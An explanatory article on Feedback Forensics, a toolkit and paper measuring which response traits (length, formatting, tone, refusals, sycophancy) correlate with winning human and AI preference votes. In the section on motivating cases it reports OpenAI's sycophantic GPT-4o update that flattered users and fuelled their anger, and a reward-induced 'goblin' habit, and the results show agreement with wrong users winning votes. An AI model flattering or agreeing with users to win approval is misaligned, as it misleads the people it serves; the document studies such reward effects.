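# Feedback Forensics: which personality traits preference datasets and Chatbot Arena votes reward

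## Pairwise votes and what "personality" means for a language model

Feedback Forensics is an open-source toolkit for measuring the style and manner of language models, including how long their answers run, how heavily they format them, and how warm or formal they sound. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined which of these traits are associated with winning when people choose between two AI responses, and which traits distinguish one model from another. They had a language model, the "AI annotator", label which of two responses showed a trait more, and compared the labels with people's choices. In 10,000 English-language comparisons from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, from June to August 2024, structured formatting and length were most strongly associated with winning, at 0.17 and 0.16 on a scale from -1 to 1. An enthusiastic tone scored 0.03 and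 emojis scored zero, though the two responses differed in emoji use in only about 2 percent of comparisons.

Arduin Findeis and Robert Mullins of the University of Cambridge wrote the paper with Timo Kaufmann and Eyke Hüllermeier of LMU Munich. They posted it in September 2025 and revised it in 2026, adding newer models and further checks on the AI annotator. It is also a chapter of Findeis's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (2026).

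The paper calls a trait "encouraged" if it correlates with winning votes, and "exhibited" if a model shows it more often than the model it is compared with. Neither finding establishes that adding the trait to a response would win it more votes. Findeis and colleagues warn that voters may have chosen for some other reason that correlates with the trait.

### How votes become rankings and training data

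In a pairwise comparison, somebody sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, calling a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who built the site, preferred comparisons to scores because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The project started in 2023 and later took the name LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of over 3 million votes.

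The ranking method that Chiang and colleagues described rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each language model gets one score, and the gap between two scores fixes the odds. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 1 gives A about a 73 percent chance of winning. Software looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, giving extra weight to pairings that the site rarely served. Because every score has some error, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own.

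Choices of this kind are fairly steady over time. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed, across 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. On the same pair, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. So people grew harder to please but kept preferring the same models, which makes old votes somewhat useful for studying winners and losers.

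Developers also train models on such data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as a leading example. First, a separate reward model learns from many votes to score the chosen response above the rejected one, commonly with the same logistic formula, applied to responses instead of models. The developer then has the language model write new responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring kinds of response more often. If long answers tended to win the votes, the reward model can learn to favour length even if no voter cared about it.

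### What a vote leaves out

In an example from Findeis and colleagues, several models correctly spell out the acronym HTTP. The ChatGPT version of GPT-4o uses more bold text and emojis than the version OpenAI sells to programmers, and a Gemini model writes a longer response with different formatting. If a visitor prefers the Gemini response, the data will record the prompt, the two responses and the winner, but not the reason. The visitor may have preferred it for its length, its formatting or one helpful phrase, and the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for any of these.

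More votes alone do not solve this, because traits often occur together. A longer response, for example, often has more structure and more examples. The votes are also noisy. Findeis notes that human annotators of AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, agreed with one another only 65.7 percent of the time, and that 38.4 percent of the votes in the Arena release behind the 2024 data are ties. Earlier studies had found people favouring longer, more list-like or more assertive responses beyond what seems sensible, in some cases at the expense of accuracy. But most of those studies needed specially collected data or looked at features that a short program can count, and nobody can read a hundred thousand pairs of long responses to find what the winners share.

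### A definition built on difference

Findeis and colleagues define a personality trait as any feature of a model's responses that distinguishes them from other models' responses and that people don't usually consider a capability. This includes writing style but not coding ability. The definition doesn't concern a model's inner life. Whether a feature counts as a trait also depends on the prompts and the models being compared, so flattery would not be a trait of any model if they all flattered their users equally.

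Most experiments use a fixed list of 40 traits in five groups: format, tone, engagement and sycophancy, safety and harm, and reasoning and justification. Some of these traits fit the definition of personality only loosely.

Response length counts as a personality trait here, although few people would call word count "personality" in ordinary English. Two models can answer a question equally well in 50 words and in 500, so the difference has little to do with skill.

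Refusal is harder to classify as a personality trait. It meets both conditions, since some models decline requests that others accept, usually because of a developer's policy rather than a lack of ability. But a refusal changes the content of a response as well as its manner, and Nathan Lambert, whose usage the paper quotes, applies "personality" only to manner, which would exclude refusal. Refusal also depends heavily on the prompts. The AI annotator found a difference in refusal in 7 percent of the 2024 Arena comparisons and in 16 percent of those from PRISM, a dataset weighted towards controversial topics.

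The list includes "is more factually correct", which the second condition should exclude because getting facts right is clearly a capability. Following a requested output format, also on the list, has the same problem. The revised paper refers to "personality and related behavioural traits", which covers such entries but doesn't fix the definition. A better defence is that the annotator has no answer key, so the label records which response looks more correct to another language model. Findeis and colleagues found that this label tends to go to the same responses as the labels for structure, length, examples and confidence. They think the link is often real but that the annotator's own biases may exaggerate it. If the entry is read as "appears more correct", it is at least partly about presentation, and it is useful to have on the list for comparison with formatting and length.

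### Why this is not a personality test

Psychologists use the word "personality" differently, and some researchers give language models psychologists' questionnaires, usually a test of the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, checked this practice against six characteristics of a human trait. A trait should have an internal basis, stay stable over time, hold across situations, differ between individuals, influence behaviour, and describe the person fairly. They concluded that language models fully meet none of the six. Some of the evidence they reviewed was mixed rather than plainly negative, for instance on stability over time. The evidence against consistency across situations is stronger, because many studies found that scores shift with the wording of the prompt. Some questionnaire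 items, such as "I am the life of the party", also have no obvious meaning for a chatbot.

The same group then gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reports that differences between models made up only 3 percent of the variance in scores, and that four of the five dimensions collapsed into one. *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025) describes an opposing study, which adapted psychological testing to 18 models and presents the result as scientifically validated. Both could be partly right, because a questionnaire can give repeatable scores for a chatbot without measuring what it measures in a person.

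This dispute mostly doesn't affect Feedback Forensics, because its users never ask a model to describe itself. They compare its responses to ordinary prompts with those of other models, so they can detect verbosity, formatting and follow-up questions, which the human tests do not cover. Zierahn and colleagues include stylistic tendencies among the stable characteristics that researchers might look for in language models instead. But their point about consistency across situations still applies. A score from the toolkit describes how a model compares with particular models on particular prompts, and the definition does not require the trait to persist when either changes.

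### Sycophancy and goblins

In the first version of the paper, Findeis and colleagues motivated the toolkit with two examples, a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and the verbose, emoji-heavy variant of Llama 4 Maverick that appeared on Chatbot Arena. The revision added a third example, OpenAI's trouble with goblins.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy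 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Tests before the launch had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have settled the disagreement, and it launched the update based on the users' response. A thumbs-up rates a single response, so the episode is evidence about the risks of relying on user approval in general and only indirectly about pairwise votes.

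ChatGPT's mentions of goblins took longer to notice. Its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit continued in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to the training for "Nerdy", an optional playful style that accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same tasks without those words.

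Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning does not reliably confine a habit to the setting that earned the reward, and that reusing a model's outputs as training examples can spread the habit further. The company retired the Nerdy style in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and that model showed the same habit of mentioning creatures. The habit came from a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage a personality, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that human voters had asked for goblins.

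### Inverse Constitutional AI and what the toolkit adds

A fixed list of 40 traits would probably have missed the goblins, because none of the traits concerns creatures. To find traits that nobody thought to list, the toolkit uses Findeis and colleagues' earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI. In ordinary constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles, the "constitution", and a language model judges responses by it. The inverse method starts with a set of votes and searches for a short list of at most n written principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the votes as possible.

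A language model first sees a pair of responses and the vote, and proposes principles that would explain the vote, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups near-duplicates and keeps one principle at random from each group. A language model then applies every remaining principle to every pair, choosing the first response, the second, or "not relevant". The method discards principles that do not help reproduce the votes or that apply to fewer than 10 percent of the pairs, and ranks the rest by correct choices minus incorrect ones.

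To test whether the principles captured the votes rather than just the judging model's own preferences, Findeis and colleagues took human choices from AlpacaEval and flipped them, so that the less popular response counted as the winner. A language model given no principles matched 27 percent of the flipped choices. Given principles derived from 65 examples, it matched 66 percent on pairs not used to derive them. However, the principles don't preserve all the information in the votes, and other lists might do about as well. A good constitution may therefore explain the votes, but it doesn't prove what the voters had in mind.

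Feedback Forensics reuses these steps but scores each trait separately, on one fixed scale and with a confidence interval. It also extends the method from votes to models by treating "model X wrote this response" as a vote for that response. The fixed scale matters most when comparing groups of voters. Findeis and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on expert and non-expert votes over the same 1,000 comparisons and got two lists with no principle in common. One had "provides more detailed explanations" where the other had "provides a more detailed analysis", so the difference between the groups could not be calculated. Most of the paper's experiments therefore use a shared list of traits, which makes the groups comparable but can only detect traits on the list.

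## How the toolkit measures a trait, and how reliable its AI annotators are

Feedback Forensics computes every score by comparing the AI annotator's trait labels with a second set of labels on the same pairs of responses. The second set marks either the responses that won the human votes or the responses from one particular model.

### From response pairs to labels

Each data point contains a prompt, two responses and, where available, the names of the models that wrote them. Preference datasets already include human votes. To study a model, software adds a label marking that model's response as the chosen one. For example, if GPT-5.3 is being studied and the other response is from Claude Opus 4.7, the label marks the GPT-5.3 response. If GPT-5.3 wrote both responses or neither, the software leaves the label empty and excludes the pair.

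A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in most of the paper's experiments, labels the traits. Findeis and colleagues ask it to compare responses rather than score them, because judging which of two responses is friendlier is easier than rating friendliness consistently across thousands of responses. The annotator receives the two responses in shuffled order and instructions such as "Select the response that is more polite". For each instruction it answers A, B, "None" if the instruction does not apply to the pair, or "Both" if the trait is either present or absent and both responses have it. To save money, one call covers several traits, which may make their labels more alike than if the model were asked about each trait separately.

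The prompt allows no other ties and tells the annotator to vote even when it is unsure. In *Feedback Forensics Annotations*, the developer account rdnfn says the released labels also mark pairs in which a trait is equal in both responses, but the prompt has no answer for "equal". Two responses of nearly the same length will therefore often be labeled as differing in length.

### The forty traits

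The standard list has eight traits about format, such as structure, length, bold text and emojis, and ten about tone, such as politeness, enthusiasm, formality and creativity. Another ten concern engagement and sycophancy, such as complimenting the user's question, agreeing even when the user is wrong, and ending with a follow-up question. Six concern safety and harm, such as refusing to answer or using offensive language. The last six concern reasoning and justification, such as confidence, examples, references to sources and factual correctness.

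Findeis and colleagues drew the candidate traits from research on models' quirks and annotators' biases, online discussions of how models differ, and the results of automatic tools that find traits in data, including Inverse Constitutional AI. According to Findeis, the researchers could add a candidate to the list if several sources treated it as relevant, if it had performed well in the toolkit's own experiments, or if they thought it would interest users, as long as the list didn't already include something similar. The revised paper implies that every trait on the list met at least two of these criteria.

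The list probably favours traits that give clear results, because the traits were chosen partly for having performed well. So the number of listed traits that are encouraged is not a good guide to how much of a model's manner affects voters. Users can replace the list with their own.

### Relevance, kappa and strength

The toolkit's main score combines two quantities. Relevance measures how often the trait distinguishes the responses at all:

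relevance = pairs in which the annotator picked one response / all pairs

Agreement measures how often the two sets of labels match. Ties drop out of it:

agreement = pairs in which both sets picked the same response / pairs in which both sets picked a response

Random labels would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for comparing two judges, corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1:

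kappa = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

The usual version estimates chance from how often each judge picks the first or the second position. Two judges who each picked the first response 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of pairs without reading anything. Feedback Forensics does not need this estimate, because the annotator sees the responses in random order. An annotator that ignored the content would match the human choice half the time, even if it always picked the first response. With chance fixed at 0.5, the formula becomes

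kappa = 2 × agreement − 1

and the main score is

strength = kappa × relevance.

Fixing chance agreement at 0.5 makes a large difference in some datasets. In the model comparisons, the files always store the two models in the same order, so the target label is always in the same position. The usual estimate then equals the observed agreement, which makes kappa zero or undefined for every model and trait. In MultiPref, a dataset with expert and non-expert votes, 77 percent of the preference labels fall on the second stored response. The usual estimate would shrink the conciseness score there from -0.29 to -0.06. The 2024 Arena data store the responses in random order, so the two versions of kappa are practically the same.

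In the 2024 Arena data, for example, the annotator picked a more structured response in 7,082 of the 10,000 comparisons, so structured formatting has a relevance of 0.71. Kappa was 0.24, which gives an agreement of (1 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.62, meaning that the more structured response won about 62 percent of the comparisons that had both a structure label and a winner. Strength is kappa times relevance, or 0.24 × 0.71 = 0.17.

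By contrast, the annotator picked a response for "is more offensive" in only 70 of the 10,000 comparisons. The more offensive response won about 87 percent of those that had a winner, giving a kappa of 0.74 but a strength of only 0.005. Without the relevance weight, offensiveness would rank as the most encouraged trait in the dataset.

The win rates below follow from the kappa values that Findeis and colleagues report for the 2024 Arena data.

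| Trait | Relevance | Kappa | Win rate, ties excluded | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 62% | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.96 | 0.16 | 58% | 0.16 |
| More concise | 0.47 | -0.20 | 40% | -0.09 |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | 0.27 | -0.18 | 41% | -0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.07 | -0.75 | 13% | -0.05 |
| More offensive | 0.007 | 0.74 | 87% | 0.005 |

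The weighting keeps rare traits from dominating the ranking, but it obscures how much a trait matters when it appears. Refusing and acknowledging uncertainty have the same strength, -0.05, yet the refusing response won only about one comparison in eight, while the response that acknowledged more uncertainty won about two in five. Kappa, which the toolkit also reports, is a better measure of how refusals fare.

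A trait's strength also cannot exceed its relevance. The two responses differed in emoji use in only about 2 percent of the Arena comparisons, so the strength for emojis could not have exceeded 0.02 even if the response with more emojis had won every time. A strength near zero can mean that voters were indifferent to a trait or that they rarely saw responses that differed in it.

Another problem is that verbosity and conciseness, which are opposites, have strengths of different sizes (0.16 and -0.09). This is mostly because the annotator picked a more verbose response in 96 percent of comparisons but a more concise one in only 47 percent. Where it gave both labels, they were almost perfectly opposed, with a kappa of -0.99 according to Findeis. The gap therefore comes mainly from the annotator's inconsistent threshold for when a trait applies, rather than from voters' preferences.

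### Testing for significance

To estimate how much a trait's strength might vary by chance, Findeis and colleagues resample the comparisons with replacement 10,000 times and recalculate the strength each time. For structured formatting, this gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.19.

Feedback Forensics also runs a binomial test, which calculates how likely the observed agreement would be if the true rate were 50 percent or lower. For a negative strength, it tests against a true rate of 50 percent or higher. A result normally counts as significant if this probability is below 0.05, but testing 40 traits would produce some false alarms, so Feedback Forensics divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125 for 40 traits. Choosing the direction after seeing the sign of the strength roughly doubles the rate of false alarms, though this matters little for the larger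 effects in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons.

The test uses agreement but not relevance, so a trait with a tiny strength can still be statistically significant. More importantly, neither the test nor the interval accounts for annotator errors. Resampling changes which comparisons enter the calculation but not their labels, so the interval around 0.17 could be just as narrow if Gemini systematically misjudged which response was more structured.

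### Checking the annotator against people

To check whether the AI's labels match human judgement, two of the paper's authors labelled 101 random comparisons from the 2024 Arena data for ten traits, without seeing the AI's answers. For each comparison and trait, they first decided whether the trait applied and, if so, which response showed it more. If only one of them thought a trait applied, the merged label followed that person's choice. If they picked opposite responses, the trait counted as not applicable. This rule removes cases where they directly disagreed, which are probably also hard for the AI, so it may make the AI look somewhat more accurate than it is.

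For the paper's results, Gemini labels each pair once. Where both Gemini and the merged human label selected a response, they agreed 88 percent of the time, averaged over the ten traits. An earlier version of the check, reported in Findeis's thesis, used one labeller and gave 86 percent. Agreement was 95 percent for both verbosity and conciseness, 89 percent for structured formatting and 84 percent for confidence. For factual correctness it was only 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

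The two people agreed with each other 90 percent of the time on which response was more factually correct, so ambiguity in the question doesn't explain the poor result for this trait. But the sample is small. If Gemini picked a response for this trait as often as it did in the full dataset, the 64 percent rests on about 30 comparisons at most.

In the 2024 Arena data, the annotator's labels for factual correctness and confidence agree with a kappa of 0.59. Its factual correctness labels agree with human labels 64 percent of the time, a kappa of only 0.28. The samples differ, but this suggests that Gemini's correctness label may match how confident a response sounds more closely than what people judge to be correct. Random labelling mistakes would pull a trait's strength towards zero, but mistakes that favour confident or detailed responses could push it up, because such responses also tend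 to win votes. The measured strength of 0.11 for factual correctness could therefore be too low or too high.

Findeis and colleagues got better labels from a setup in which the annotator labels each pair three times and a choice counts only if all three answers match. This raised Gemini's average agreement on the choice of response from 88 to 95 percent, and on factual correctness from 64 to 78 percent. GPT-5-mini reached 96 percent on factual correctness in the same setup. Findeis and colleagues judged the improvement from repeated labelling too small to justify three times the cost, and GPT-5-mini was also notably more expensive. But they estimate that all the new annotations in the revised paper cost slightly less than 150 dollars, so they could have afforded to repeat at least the main results with the better setup.

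Deciding whether a trait applies was harder than choosing a response, both for Gemini and for the two human annotators. Gemini's single labels matched the merged human labels on this question 80 percent of the time on average, but only 59 percent of the time for conciseness. The two people agreed on whether politeness applied in 78 percent of comparisons, but given how often each said it did, they would have agreed about 76 percent of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.09. For confidence, it was 0.10. Because strength is multiplied by relevance, these disagreements directly affect the main score, and two reasonable annotators could rank the traits differently even if they agreed on every choice of response.

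The check against human labels covers ten traits, a quarter of the list. Findeis and colleagues chose them from the top and bottom of an earlier ranking, which used GPT-4o-mini as the annotator. "Provides more examples" and "acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more" reached the top five and bottom five, respectively, only in the final ranking, so nobody compared their labels with human ones. Nobody checked the labels for enthusiasm, emojis, compliments or agreement with the user either. Another weakness is that two authors did the human labelling, which they attribute to limited resources. People outside the project might understand the trait names differently. The labels from the check are public, so others can recompute the results or test another annotator on the same comparisons.

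### Replacing Gemini with Claude

A Gemini annotator might favour responses from other Gemini models. To test for this, Findeis and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat the labelling for their model comparisons. They had paired ten models' responses to 500 prompts with GPT-4o's responses, which gave 4,971 usable pairs. They did not use an OpenAI model as the second annotator because GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, appears in every pair.

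Two annotators can differ without favouritism, for example because one has a stricter idea of what counts as formal. To remove these general differences, the researchers used the three GPT models as a baseline, because neither annotator belongs to that family. For bold and italic text, the four Claude models' strengths were on average 0.14 lower with Gemini's labels than with Haiku's, while the GPT models' strengths were 0.11 higher. Subtracting the GPT change from the Claude change gives -0.25, the part specific to the Claude family.

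Averaged over all 40 traits, switching the annotator from Gemini to Haiku lowered the Gemini models' strengths by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, relative to the GPT models. Both shifts are in the direction favouritism would predict, but they are small because positive and negative shifts on individual traits cancel out. Ignoring the sign, the typical shift on a single trait was 0.11 for the Gemini family and 0.07 for the Claude family.

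The largest shift, 0.54, was for "provides conclusions without full reasoning". On this trait, every model's strength was between -0.01 and 0.05 with Gemini's labels, but strengths ranged from -0.46 to 0.58 with Haiku's. Strength cannot exceed relevance, so Haiku must have picked a response in at least 58 percent of the GPT-5.1-Chat pairs. The annotators evidently disagreed about when the trait applied, much as the two people did over politeness. Findeis and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the shift reflects favouritism or a different reading of the trait, and they advise confirming any difference between model families with a second annotator.

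Some disagreements were unrelated to either annotator's model family. On casual language, GPT-5.1-Chat scored 0.03 with Gemini's labels and 0.63 with Haiku's. The paper's main chart of models over time originally included this trait, but the revision replaced it with a trait on which the annotators agreed more.

When both annotators found a significant effect, they agreed on its sign 95.5 percent of the time, but this figure excludes cases where only one of them found an effect. Counting those cases as disagreements, and cases where neither found a significant effect as agreements, lowers the rate to about 78 percent for the Claude and GPT models and 68 percent for the Gemini models. The two annotators ranked the ten models fairly similarly on a given trait, with a median rank correlation of 0.83, compared with about 0.93 for one annotator across resampled data. Large differences appeared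 with both annotators. Both placed all three Gemini models at about 0.7 for bold and italic text and gave GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat clearly negative scores. A difference of 0.1 between two model families on one trait is much less reliable.

Findeis and colleagues ran this test only on the model comparisons. They did not have Haiku relabel the 2024 Arena data, MultiPref or PRISM, where most strengths are well below 0.2 and a change in the annotator's threshold could reorder the traits. A smaller experiment suggests this could happen. With Gemini's labels on the full MultiPref data, the traits structured formatting and confidence have strengths of 0.23 and 0.06. When Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 of these comparisons with expert votes, the strengths were 0.12 and 0.21. This does not show that Gemini's ranking is wrong, because the sample and the voters also differed,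 and GPT-4o-mini had matched the human labels less well than Gemini in the three-label setup. With both annotators, the votes encouraged both traits.

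## Which traits go with winning votes

Findeis and colleagues found that people in the 2024 Arena data tended to vote for responses with more structured formatting (strength 0.17) and for longer responses (0.16). People also favoured, less strongly, factual correctness as judged by Gemini (0.11), examples (0.10), confidence (0.10), bold or italic text (0.08) and numbered lists (0.08). They tended to vote against conciseness (-0.09), an avoidant tone (-0.07), refusals (-0.05), admissions of uncertainty (-0.05) and closing follow-up questions (-0.03), though no trait in either group decides most votes.

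### Enthusiasm, emojis and agreement

Enthusiasm has a strength of only 0.03. But when the annotator found a difference in enthusiasm and the vote had a winner, the more enthusiastic response won about 59 percent of the time. The longer response won 58 percent of the time. Enthusiasm scores lower than length mainly because responses differed in it less often, in just 18 percent of comparisons. A model that was enthusiastic in almost every answer, like the arena version of Llama 4 Maverick, would differ from its opponents far more often, so the low score is weak evidence that voters would ignore its tone.

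The score of zero for emojis is even less conclusive. The annotator found a difference in about 200 comparisons, of which perhaps 120 had a winner, if ties were as common as in the rest of the data. The response with more emojis won about 54 percent of those, with a margin of error of about nine points. Emojis could therefore somewhat reduce a response's chances of winning, or improve them more than length does.

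Agreeing with the user has a strength of 0.04, and agreeing even when the user is wrong has one of 0.02. Both traits are uncommon, but for each, the more agreeable response won about 65 percent of the time. This fits OpenAI's admission that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, although Findeis and colleagues did not check the labels for these two traits against human labels.

### MultiPref and PRISM

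Findeis and colleagues tested the same 40 traits on two other datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, with prompts from several older collections. Each comparison has two labels from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4-Turbo. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics, with voters from many demographic groups.

The table gives each trait's strength and, in brackets, how often the response showing more of the trait won, excluding ties. The win rates follow from the kappa values in the paper, and the MultiPref column combines the four human labels.

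| Trait | 2024 Arena data | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 (58%) | 0.34 (68%) | 0.26 (64%) |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 (62%) | 0.23 (75%) | 0.09 (73%) |
| More examples | 0.10 (62%) | 0.22 (75%) | 0.11 (70%) |
| More factually correct | 0.11 (68%) | 0.07 (76%) | 0.13 (76%) |
| More confident | 0.10 (62%) | 0.06 (65%) | 0.10 (61%) |
| More enthusiastic | 0.03 (59%) | 0.09 (73%) | 0.02 (56%) |
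| More polite | 0.01 (51%) | 0.14 (71%) | 0.15 (63%) |
| More ethical considerations | 0.00 (49%) | 0.08 (66%) | 0.13 (64%) |
| More concise | -0.09 (40%) | -0.29 (28%) | -0.23 (36%) |
| Refuses to answer | -0.05 (13%) | 0.01 (59%) | -0.05 (34%) |
| More offensive | 0.01 (87%) | -0.01 (15%) | -0.01 (29%) |

Longer responses did well in all three datasets, though least well in Chatbot Arena. Structured formatting has its lowest strength in PRISM because the annotator found a difference in structure in only 20 percent of PRISM comparisons, against 71 percent in the Arena data. When there was a difference, the more structured response won more often in PRISM than in the Arena data.

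The annotator found a difference in politeness in 42 percent of the Arena comparisons, and voters split almost evenly between the more and less polite responses. They also split almost evenly on ethical considerations, which differed in 19 percent. Both traits were associated with winning in MultiPref and PRISM. However, the politeness labels are not very reliable. In the test with two annotators, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a politeness strength of 0.47 with Gemini's labels and -0.22 with Claude Haiku's. Gemini labelled all three datasets, so a constant bias would not produce the contrast between them, but Gemini may recognise politeness better in some kinds of response than in others.

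The datasets differ most on refusals and offensive language. Responses that refused won about one in eight comparisons in the Arena data, one in three in PRISM and three in five in MultiPref. Offensive responses won most of their few comparisons in the Arena data and lost most elsewhere. One likely reason is that Arena visitors write their own prompts, so a refusal denies them something they want. MultiPref's annotators judged responses to other people's prompts, some from a collection Anthropic built to train models to be harmless.

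Movva and colleagues, in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), found the same pattern without a fixed list of traits. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks data into a small number of recurring features, to find consistent differences between paired responses, then used regression to test which differences predicted the choice. Across seven datasets, a few understandable features accounted for most of what black-box models could predict about people's choices. Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples in the Arena data improved safety by 37 percent without reducing general performance.

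The results on tone also depend on the dataset. *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while the annotators of PRISM and Anthropic's HH-RLHF disliked them. Findeis and colleagues likewise measured a strength of -0.05 for casual language in PRISM, where the more casual response won only 35 percent of the time, and 0.02 in the Arena data.

### Experts, non-experts and an AI judge

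Because MultiPref has several labels for each comparison, Findeis and colleagues could compare groups of annotators on the same responses. They split the expert labels into two sets, each covering all the comparisons, and did the same with the non-expert labels.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
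| More bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | -0.26, -0.27 | -0.31, -0.32 | -0.32 |

All the groups favoured the same traits, but experts generally favoured them least strongly and GPT-4-Turbo most strongly. The gap between GPT-4-Turbo and the non-experts is too small to mean much on length, but it is clearer on formatting and formality. The gap between experts and non-experts on length is unlikely to be due to sampling, because two sets from the same group never differed by more than 0.02. That gap also appeared in a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, where verbosity had a strength of 0.23 with expert votes and 0.35 with non-expert votes.

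Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI judge may follow simpler rules of thumb than people do, and that non-experts may follow simpler ones than experts. That is plausible, but experts' votes would also correlate less with these traits if the votes were noisier, or if experts were responding to errors that the listed traits don't capture. Whatever the reason, a developer who replaced expert votes with GPT-4-Turbo's would be training on a somewhat stronger preference for length and formatting.

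### Emails and songs

The preference for length also depends on the task. In his thesis, Findeis compared three writing tasks from the 2024 Arena data. Verbosity had a strength of 0.20 for songwriting and 0.16 for résumés and cover letters, but -0.03 for professional emails. Conciseness, which voters disliked overall, scored 0.10 for emails. Formal language scored 0.14 for résumés and -0.08 for emails, so voters seem to have preferred short, fairly informal emails.

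Findeis reports these figures without confidence intervals, and his selection of the five traits that differed most between tasks probably exaggerates the differences. The differences still make sense, since long emails annoy readers and a song needs room for its verses. The overall verbosity score of 0.16 is an average over whatever people asked in summer 2024, and it could be very different on a site where visitors mostly wrote emails.

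### Traits that occur together

All these scores are correlations, and Findeis and colleagues write that they cannot establish causality or intent. This is partly because the traits overlap heavily. Findeis compared the annotator's labels for different traits in the 2024 Arena data and found a kappa of 0.60, or about 80 percent agreement, between structured formatting and verbosity. Kappa was 0.71 between verbosity and examples, 0.69 between structured formatting and examples, and 0.45 between structured formatting and factual correctness. If voters cared only about examples, verbosity and structured formatting would still have positive scores, because examples take up space and often come in lists.

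The discouraged traits overlap even more. When the labels for refusal and avoidant tone both applied, they always went to the same response, and the label for admitting uncertainty usually did too. These are three of the five most discouraged traits, but they largely reflect a single finding, that Arena voters dislike refusals. Refusals also tend to be short, which inflates the measured preference for verbosity. But they appear in only 7 percent of comparisons, and a rough calculation attributes about 0.03 of verbosity's 0.16 to them.

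Strength also does not control for which model wrote a response. If the most capable models of 2024 happened to write long answers, length would correlate with winning even if voters cared only about content.

A correlation is enough to influence a reward model, but it is only weak evidence about whether adding headings to a finished answer would win more votes. An experiment that changed only the headings would be much better evidence.

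### Style control

Chatbot Arena's own researchers had tried to separate some of these influences a year earlier. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, introduced style control, which adds style to the Bradley-Terry model. Each model keeps its score, and every style feature gets a coefficient of its own:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

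The scores a and b are as before, each z measures how the responses differ in one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature. The features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each z is A's count minus B's, divided by the sum of the two and then put on a scale common to all the features. An extra 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

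This regression gives each model its own score, so a style does not appear to win votes just because a better model usually writes that way.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A weight of 0.249 means that, between two equally rated models, a response one standard deviation longer wins about 56 percent of the time. The weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the model includes length, so most of the apparent advantage of lists was shared with length. Findeis and colleagues instead rank structured formatting slightly ahead of verbosity. Their "structured formatting" covers more than a count of lists and headers, but some of its 0.17 probably reflects length.

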